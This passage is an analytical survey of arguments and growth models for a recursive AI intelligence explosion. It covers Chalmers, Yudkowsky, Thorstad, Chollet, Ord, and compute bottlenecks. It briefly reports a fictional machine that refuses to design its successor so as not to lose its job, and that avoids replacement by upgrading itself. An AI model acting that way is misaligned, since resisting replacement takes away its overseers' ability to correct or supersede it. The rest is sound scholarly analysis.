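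The third premise contains the step Good left out, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers names this the *proportionality thesis* and calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. The halving chain is his example of how it could fail.

The thesis has to hold only until AI++ is reached. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, a chain of 10 per cent gains starting at the human level reaches it in 49 generations. Chalmers also allows the thesis to hold for only one type of system, as long as humans can build the first member of that type and each member can build a better one.

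### What counts as more intelligent

The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the steady chain gains the same number of points in every generation, so the gains no longer grow in proportion to the score. Chalmers concedes that for any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled version on which it fails. He therefore restricts it to scales that match our intuitions well enough that a high score means a mind far beyond ours. This restriction is reasonable, but our intuitions about such minds are a poor basis for measurement.

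Some people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, but Chalmers's argument does not need it to be. It needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. It also needs a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming ability, for instance, and H the ability to do science.

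This version is easier to test, because programming ability is easier to measure than general intelligence. But the argument could also fail in another way. AI systems might become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at anything else, and G would then explode while the rest of the world hardly changed. Chalmers thinks it is an open question how closely such capacities are correlated.

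The exceptions in Chalmers's three premises are *defeaters*, which prevent humans or machines from using a capacity they have. Situational defeaters include wars, disasters and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters include a decision not to build more intelligent systems, or active prevention by others. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. AI+ systems might also decide that creating successors is not in their interest. Good mentions a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought the machine could avoid being replaced by gradually adding new equipment to itself.

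### Faster thinking and better thinking

A machine can improve by thinking faster or by thinking better, and the two are easily confused. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an explosion in speed alone. Suppose computer designers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI systems running on those computers take over the design work. After two years the designers are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

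Chalmers treats this speed explosion as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Even if generation times shrink as in Solomonoff's example, so that the halving chain above runs through all its generations in four years, it still stops at 121.4.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, illustrates the distinction with a society of simulated minds living in simulated surroundings, all running on the same computers. If the computers become twice as fast, the minds think twice as fast, but everything around them also happens twice as fast. People outside see a speed-up, but the minds notice no change and cannot solve any problem that was beyond them before.

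Faster machine thinking would still matter a great deal to people who think at ordinary human speed. A thousand good researchers who think a hundred times faster than we do could do a century of thinking in a year. Chalmers therefore suggests that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. But faster hardware by itself is only a reason to expect the same kind of thinking sooner.

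### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the missing premise into a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky asked how large these returns are and whether they stay large as the AI keeps reinvesting them.

Yudkowsky illustrates self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. He says he isn't arguing from analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. Fermi let *k* rise to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge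 after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same *k* can therefore produce growth rates that differ by a factor of about a thousand, depending on how long each round takes.

He then sketches three possibilities for AI. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If 1,000 units of thinking yield a gain equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.91 units, reinvesting that gain increases it only in the third decimal place. In that case, millions of artificial von Neumanns would achieve little more than one.

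In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI systems gradually take over more of the world's research and growth speeds up, but no single AI matters much relative to the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, the economist who modeled world output as a series of growth modes. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, so one AI can improve its software or acquire more hardware without waiting for new chip factories.

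Yudkowsky supports the explosion with evidence from human evolution. If each further gain in intelligence were exponentially harder to find, getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not take ten times as long. This is some evidence against the fizzle, at least for brains between those of *Australopithecus* and ours. It is weaker evidence about how hard the next step is for engineers, who work on different hardware in a different way. It also comes only from our own lineage, and if our ancestors' brains had stopped improving, nobody would be here to examine the record. Yudkowsky calls this version of the comparison heavily oversimplified.

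Yudkowsky's other evidence is the history of technology. Agriculture, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use them to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper. This history shows that past growth lacked a feedback loop that AI might have, but not how strong that loop would be. Someone who expects combustion can point out that, over the same history, billions of clever people reinvested everything they learned and produced only steady exponential growth.

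Yudkowsky knew that informal arguments like these would not settle the matter. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which historical observations would refute that curve, which would make the disagreement testable. One way to begin is to turn the curves into growth equations.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he objects to the assumption that growth will then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

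Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept Moore's law going even though the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the people working on them, so replacing the people with machines will not remove it.

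However, Moore's law continued throughout that period because firms kept adding researchers and money. If better AI also means many more researchers, effort could grow faster than difficulty. Thorstad notes that several growth models used to argue the opposite view already include falling research productivity. His evidence makes the steady chain of improvements less likely for a fixed amount of effort, but whether the loop speeds up depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

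The argument also depends on how much additional copies of an AI would add to research output. *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, replies to sceptics including Thorstad. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that two copies of an AI are not like two human researchers, who bring different ideas and training. The co-author answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava, one of the most talented at her laboratory. The co-author argued that a firm that keeps hiring engineers has to accept less talented ones, whereas every copy of Ava would be as good as the original and could retrain in a new field. The critic accepted this for a few copies, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to have all her blind spots. Neither had measurements, but an experimenter could get some by adding copies of an AI to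 a research project and recording how much its output rises.

Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Building factories and generating power are plausible slow parts. Even so, a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of research into a year. An intelligent designer can also look for another way of doing the slow part. Yudkowsky prefers economics to physics as a model for this reason, since the uranium bricks in a reactor do not rearrange themselves when someone inserts a control rod.

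Physical limits also stop growth eventually. Thorstad points out that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out endless growth, but sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the limit. The two are answering different questions, since a limit rules out infinite intelligence but would still allow machines a hundred times as intelligent as people if it is far enough away.

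Thorstad also argues that rapid improvement in hardware has not brought equally rapid improvement in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. This is a strong point against treating hardware as a proxy for intelligence. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same gains look exponential when measured in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, although its growth so far has come with rapidly rising spending and cannot show what AI systems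 would achieve by themselves.

Thorstad is most convincing on how little positive evidence there is for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers relies mainly on a single comparison: Turing differed fairly little from an average human in his capacity for design, yet he helped to produce the computer while the average human produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this samples one moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains would hold up for another 49 generations. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

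Davidson and his co-author respond partly by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and would be nearly as worrying. This is a fair response to the demand for extraordinary evidence, since a less extraordinary claim needs less evidence, but it does not fix the problem with the Turing example. Thorstad shows that nobody has established the missing premise, but he does not show that gains would shrink fast enough for progress to level off near the human range.

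### Chollet: intelligence needs a world

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a different objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Good and Chalmers treat intelligence as something that a single machine has and can increase. Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for a body, an environment and a set of problems, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more. He also argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He pointed out that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed a mind greater than their own. Civilisation as a whole does improve itself, he wrote, but it has done so for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

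Part of this argument is weak. Human brains could not redesign themselves, so their failure to do so is poor evidence about machines that can. Culture also cannot fully explain human ability, because a chimpanzee raised among people does not become a scientist.

A supporter of the explosion can also accept that civilisation is the real designer. AI systems can learn from the books and software that people have already produced. Good expected his machine to have a large store of information and to be fluent in ordinary language, so that its teachers could instruct it quickly. Many such systems working together would have a culture of their own. On this view, civilisation itself would undergo the explosion, and the disagreement with Chollet is about whether its growth would speed up once machines did most of its thinking.

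The strongest part of his case is that researchers usually have to test their ideas in the world, and some tests take months no matter who had the idea. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated researchers who differ only in how well they choose which idea to test. Even one who always chose the best available idea took 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 when each test took one. Luuk built the fixed testing time into the simulation, so it illustrates the argument more than it supports it. He also accepts that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error. The objection is therefore stronger for drugs and new chips than for software, where an AI can test many of its ideas on a computer, though some of those tests still require a long and expensive training run.

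### No clock and no cast

Good did not say how long a generation takes, so his argument fits very different timescales equally well. In the steady chain, intelligence grows a hundredfold in less than a year if a new machine appears every week, in 49 years if one appears every year, and in nearly fifteen centuries if one appears every thirty years.

Later authors added only loose timescales. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems that far surpass humans. Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. He expects those steps to be quick because AI+ would run on much faster hardware than ours, a reason that belongs to the argument about speed.

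The argument is just as vague about the agent. Good wrote about "the first ultraintelligent machine", which suggests a single machine designing its successor alone. But his reasoning works equally well if thousands of machines share the work with human engineers, or if rival firms and governments each build their own. He added that the machine would be our last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky both quote the passage without this condition, although it is the one place where Good raised who would be in charge.

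These gaps make the argument very hard to refute. Suppose that a machine better than any human at designing AI exists, and that ten years later progress is still ordinary. A believer can say that each generation of machines takes a long time. If governments stop the research, Chalmers can count that as a defeater. He does not count everything that prevents an explosion as a defeater, since that would make his conclusion trivial, but he admits that the distinction between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it is blurry.

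A fair test would follow several generations of AI systems, each designed mainly by the one before, and measure how much each improved on its predecessor for the same effort. Steady or growing gains would support the forecast of an intelligence explosion, while gains that kept halving would be strong evidence against it. The two sides would first have to agree on how to measure improvement, what counts as a new generation, and how to separate the machines' contribution from that of the people and computers supporting them.

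## The mathematics of the feedback loop

Whether each gain in AI makes the next one easier or harder to obtain comes down to a single number once someone writes Good's argument as an equation. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that the speed of progress depends only on the capability they already have:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the returns exponent r determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r = 1, doubling the systems' capability doubles the rate of progress. If r is below 1, the rate less than doubles, and if r is above 1, it more than doubles.

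### Three regimes

If dA/dt = kA^r, dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as A grows, so growth is slower than exponential. If r equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate rises as A grows and growth is hyperbolic, which means A reaches infinity at a finite date.

Suppose that capability starts at 1 and that k is 0.7 a year, so that capability at first doubles about once a year.

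| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 33 | 412 |
| 7 | 30 | 134 | 310 million |
| 7.14 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The solution is (1 + 0.14t)^5 for r = 0.8 and 1/(1 − 0.14t)^5 for r = 1.2. The second grows without limit as t approaches about 7.1 years, when the bracket reaches zero, because each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last and infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

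It would be a coincidence if r were exactly 1, but Sandberg describes how some economists have argued for it by elimination. If r is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date. If r is below 1, running the equation backwards brings knowledge to zero at some past date (7.1 years before the start in the example). The economists found both results implausible, and only r = 1 avoids them. Sandberg objects that a model can be useful without holding for all time.

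Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest another way for growth to stay close to exponential. People might put up barriers whenever progress seemed too fast and remove them whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for human research that several models of AI progress now borrow:

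dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant representing their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make only twice as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced, the same number of researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

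With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model always grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones explained the exponential growth of real technology by the growing number of researchers.

AI could close the loop without more people. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, shows how. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is the computing power available to run them, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

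dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. The feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research if λ is greater than β. Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.8, r is 1.3 and growth is hyperbolic, but if λ is 0.4, r is 0.9 and the growth rate keeps falling.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback loop with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher doubles efficiency by writing two papers in two months, and the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months if the pattern continued. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long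 as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

Solomonoff, who described the speed explosion, closed the loop in a similar way in his 1985 equations, which Sandberg sets out. A steady flow of money buys AI researchers, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the combined human and AI research community. Suppose that computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years, and that the money would buy the equivalent of the human research community each year at the starting price. The combined community then becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the time until the singularity less than five times as long. However, the equations leave out any tendency for ideas to become harder to find,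 so they describe an unusually favourable case.

In 1999, Hans Moravec began with an even more favourable assumption, that computer speed rises exponentially with knowledge. He decided this was far too optimistic, but found that several weaker relationships between knowledge and speed also led to a singularity.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

In the version of Jones's model with AI labour, A represents algorithmic efficiency, which is easier to measure than intelligence. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

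But when A rises in the model, the same computers run more copies of the same researcher. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and points out that nobody has yet modelled the intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably includes improving both efficiency and intelligence.

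This is a reasonable argument about the pace of research, but Chalmers's worry that one capacity could explode without the others also applies. Much recent progress has come from training AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

### Rising growth rates without a singularity

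The growth equation assumes that progress depends on a power of A. Ord asks what happens if the rate of progress is some other function f(A) that always stays positive. At capability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which capability becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, there is a finite-time singularity. If it is infinite, capability eventually passes every level but remains finite at every date. For kA^r with A₀ = 1, the integral is 1/(k(r−1)) when r is above 1, which gives the 7.1 years in the table. It is infinite when r is 1 or less.

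With a power of A, growth whose percentage rate keeps rising always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is not true in general. His main example is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A grows. There is still no singularity, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Growth is doubly exponential. If capability starts at 10 and the equation has a constant of 0.7 a year in front, capability is about 100 after one year, 11,000 after two and nearly 150 million after three. After ten years it has about 1,100 digits.

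Multiplying A log A by another factor, log log A, makes growth triply exponential but still gives no singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity, as in A(log A)^1.01. The range between exponential growth and a singularity is therefore narrow if progress is continuous.

Growth could plausibly fall in the narrow zone if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, because colleagues help one another a little. Kurzweil defended the same equation by arguing that doubling a network's users doubles the number of people served, while the value to each person rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. Ord concedes that duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of the zone.

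The scale used to measure AI affects whether its progress appears to accelerate, but usually not whether it reaches a singularity. For example, if A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

This fails when one measure has a ceiling and the other does not. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. It could become infinite because a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark, even if the model lacked other abilities, such as creativity.

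### Why generation time matters

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back into progress at once. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build the next one. The generation time is how long one such round takes.

Even a fixed generation time can prevent capability from becoming infinite in finite time. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with capability A starting at 1 and time t in years, capability reaches infinity after one year. If the gains arrive only once a year, each year's capability is the previous year's plus its square. Capability is then 2 after one year, when the continuous version becomes infinite, and 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the next four years.

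Ord proves that growth in steps has a singularity if and only if the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit as the rounds continue. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If capability has a limit, even infinitely many rounds cannot raise it past that limit. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

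A singularity therefore requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough that the total time is finite. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total grows without limit. If the second takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth as long, and so on, the total is finite. Moravec had noticed that successive generations of computers lead to a singularity if their speed rises with the square of the generation number, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

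The size of each gain in A hardly matters compared with how quickly the rounds get shorter. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time, and there is no singularity. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit of time, and there is a singularity.

Suppose that each round doubles capability and takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, starting at six months. The rounds take 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 30 months. In the continuous equation, this pattern corresponds to an r of about 1.32.

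Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first eight rounds are unaffected, and they still raise capability 256-fold in 25 months. From the ninth round on, each round takes about a month, so growth becomes exponential, with capability doubling every month. At 30 months, when capability would become infinite without the minimum, it is about 8,000 times its starting level.

No one could tell the two versions apart by measuring capability during the first two years. Even the slower one then grows about 4,000-fold a year, so a minimum generation time offers little reassurance.

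Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing the next chipmaking technology can take decades, improving pretraining (the main stage of training a large model) can take months, and changing the scaffold (the software around a model) can take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

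He sketches a path with four phases. In the first, human researchers drive exponential growth. In the second, growth speeds up as AI takes over and the generation time falls. In the third, the generation time can fall no further, and growth is exponential again but much faster. In the fourth, capability levels off, perhaps because the available training data lack some kinds of information or because algorithms of that type can do no better. A hyperbola would fit well only during the second phase.

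The weakest part of the argument is its assumption of distinct rounds, because a laboratory runs many overlapping loops at different speeds. Ord accepts that some loops have no clear generations, but replies that a continuous equation with a fixed delay between a gain and its effect on progress can't produce a singularity either. To use his result, a forecaster would need to know the delays in the loops essential to progress. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

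### Self-sustaining acceleration

A forecast can require acceleration without requiring a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of improvement by more than 1 per cent.

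The total elasticity is the sum of the effects of efficiency on further progress. Efficiency affects research directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. It also affects research indirectly, by making AI systems more capable, so that they do more research. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises research output by 0.8 per cent, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress slows down. If 1 per cent more efficiency instead raised capability by 0.8 per cent, the total would be 1.14 and progress would accelerate.

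In Jones's model with AI labour, the total elasticity is r. But Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that the total stays constant. One link might weaken as AI systems approach a limit or as some other input becomes scarce, so even if progress accelerates, the acceleration may not last. Their rough calibration puts the total below the threshold at present, though rising.

An elasticity above 1 is also a weaker condition than Ord's test for a singularity. If dA/dt = A log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which approaches 1 but always stays above it. A then grows at an accelerating rate forever but never becomes infinite in finite time.

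### Estimates from past research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the ratio λ/β from the history of several kinds of software. They call this ratio r, a symbol Eth and Davidson use for a closely related quantity, but it is not the exponent in the growth equation. When research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the ratio is how many times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The exponent equals 1 + β(λ/β − 1), so it is always on the same side of 1 as the ratio. The ratio alone doesn't determine how fast growth would accelerate, since a ratio of 1.4 means an exponent of 1.4 if β is 1 but only 1.08 if β is 0.2.

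| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers (programs that look for values that make a logical formula true) excludes ratios below 1. The doubling time for SAT solvers is among the least directly measured. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a paper's claim that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

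Each row also uses only one measurement of progress, the average over the whole period. The rest comes from prior assumptions, which put the ratio anywhere from about 0.03 to 37. The researchers measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject. They warn that a different measure could change the results, and that there are too few data to choose between measures.

Their best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved continuously since 2013. They had 255 measurements of its efficiency and used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform, as the input.

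The central estimate of the ratio for Stockfish is about 0.82, slightly below the threshold of 1, but the standard error of 0.15 is too large to rule out a value above 1. The separate estimates, 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, give a growth exponent of about 0.92. A quicker but less careful method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 per cent a year) by that of testing (23 per cent), would have given a ratio of 2.4, well above the threshold.

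A long data record does not always give precise estimates. Erdil and colleagues also studied productivity in the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014 and got a ratio of about 0.25. But productivity and research effort had risen so closely together that the 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three years would for estimating λ and β separately. They could not rule out that research effort, as they measured it, had no effect on productivity.

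Eth and Davidson put the ratio for AI software between roughly 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. They rely heavily on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, especially the one for computer vision. They also divide the median improvement of algorithms in general, 28 per cent a year, by the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 per cent a year, which gives a ratio of 4. They advise treating this figure with particular caution, and it comes from the same kind of division that overstated the ratio for chess threefold.

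They then adjust the ratio upwards twice. They think it might double because better prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training. It might double again when improvements in what AI systems can do are counted, as well as improvements in how efficiently they do it. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and without them the evidence for a ratio above 1 is much weaker. The vision data also come from a period when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the increase in computing power.

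Later papers do not necessarily add new evidence. Davidson and Houlden (2025) state in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their model and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same estimates.

The speed of progress depends heavily on the ratio. Eth and Davidson suppose that AI has just automated all AI research, that the first doubling of software takes a month, and that there is no duplicated effort. With a ratio of 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With a ratio of 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, after which progress slows further. A ratio below 1 therefore rules out continued acceleration, but the first year could still bring rapid change.

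The ratio must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, doubt that these limits lie just above human ability. They roughly estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations before adulthood, and that the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If that comparison is fair, AI training could become about a hundred times more efficient just by matching human learning.

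### Telling the regimes apart

The most direct evidence would come from a series of doublings during which computing power, human labour and other outside inputs stayed constant. If each doubling took longer than the last, that would point to an exponent below 1, while progressively shorter doublings would point to self-sustaining acceleration. But these inputs have been growing, which can shorten doublings even when the exponent is below 1.

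Early data are a poor guide even without this problem. In the table at the start, the curves for r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 differ by only about 10 per cent after a year, and having to estimate k from the same data can hide most of that difference. If k is 0.81 instead of 0.7 for the r = 0.8 curve, the two curves meet after one year and are never more than 3 per cent apart before then. Six years later, the r = 1.2 curve goes to infinity while the r = 0.8 curve is at about 47.

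The closer r is to 1, the longer the difference stays small. Capability must grow 32-fold before the percentage growth rate doubles if r = 1.2, and about a million-fold if r = 1.05. Measurements of AI capability are too rough to distinguish such an exponent from 1 over a few doublings.

A singularity is even harder to detect, because the integral test depends on what happens at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This growth is easy to mistake for hyperbolic growth, but it accelerates forever without becoming infinite.

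He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. Changes in the elasticity and in the generation time would add to that evidence. An elasticity above 1 but falling suggests that the acceleration may soon end. If the generation time kept shrinking by a similar proportion each round, rapid acceleration could continue, but if it stopped shrinking, steady gains per round would produce only exponential growth.

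## Bottlenecks, and the wider loops that might remove them

The growth equation with AI labour includes thinking as the only input to research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas, data to train models, and the judgement to pick ideas worth trying. If AI systems multiply the amount of thinking while one of these stays scarce, progress can stall however clever the systems are.

Cunningham and colleagues list five possible bottlenecks. One is human labour, if AI systems lack the taste to choose good research questions, and another is data. The other three are uses of computing power: experimental compute for testing ideas, inference compute for running the AI researchers, and training compute for producing the finished model. All three use the same chips, so until a laboratory gets more chips, it can relieve one shortage only by making another worse.

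### When thinking becomes cheap

How much a shortage of one input limits output depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how easily another input can replace it. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. A laboratory that minimises its costs will use 2 per cent more computing power per researcher if σ is 2, but only 0.5 per cent more if σ is 0.5. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

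Let K be experimental compute and L the number of researchers, human or artificial. A standard formula for their combined research effort, giving both equal weight, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of KL. Suppose everything starts at 1 and the laboratory multiplies its number of researchers while experimental compute stays fixed.

| Researchers | Research effort, σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
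|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

A hundredfold increase in researchers multiplies research effort by 30 if they are good substitutes for experiments, and by less than 2 if they are poor ones. Any elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 caps research effort, but with a σ of 0.9 the cap is 512 times the starting level. A bottleneck that rules out endless acceleration might therefore hardly matter for the first few years.

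Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ changes the condition for explosive growth. They assume that AI systems can fully replace human researchers and that only algorithms improve. In Jones's equation, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas becoming harder to find.

- If σ is above 1, growth explodes if λ is greater than β, as it does without a bottleneck.
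- If σ is exactly 1, λ must first be multiplied by the weight of researchers in the formula. With λ at 0.8, β at 0.5 and equal weights, the returns exponent r falls from 1.3 to 0.9, and growth slows down.
- If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, which means that ideas become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

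### One data set, two answers

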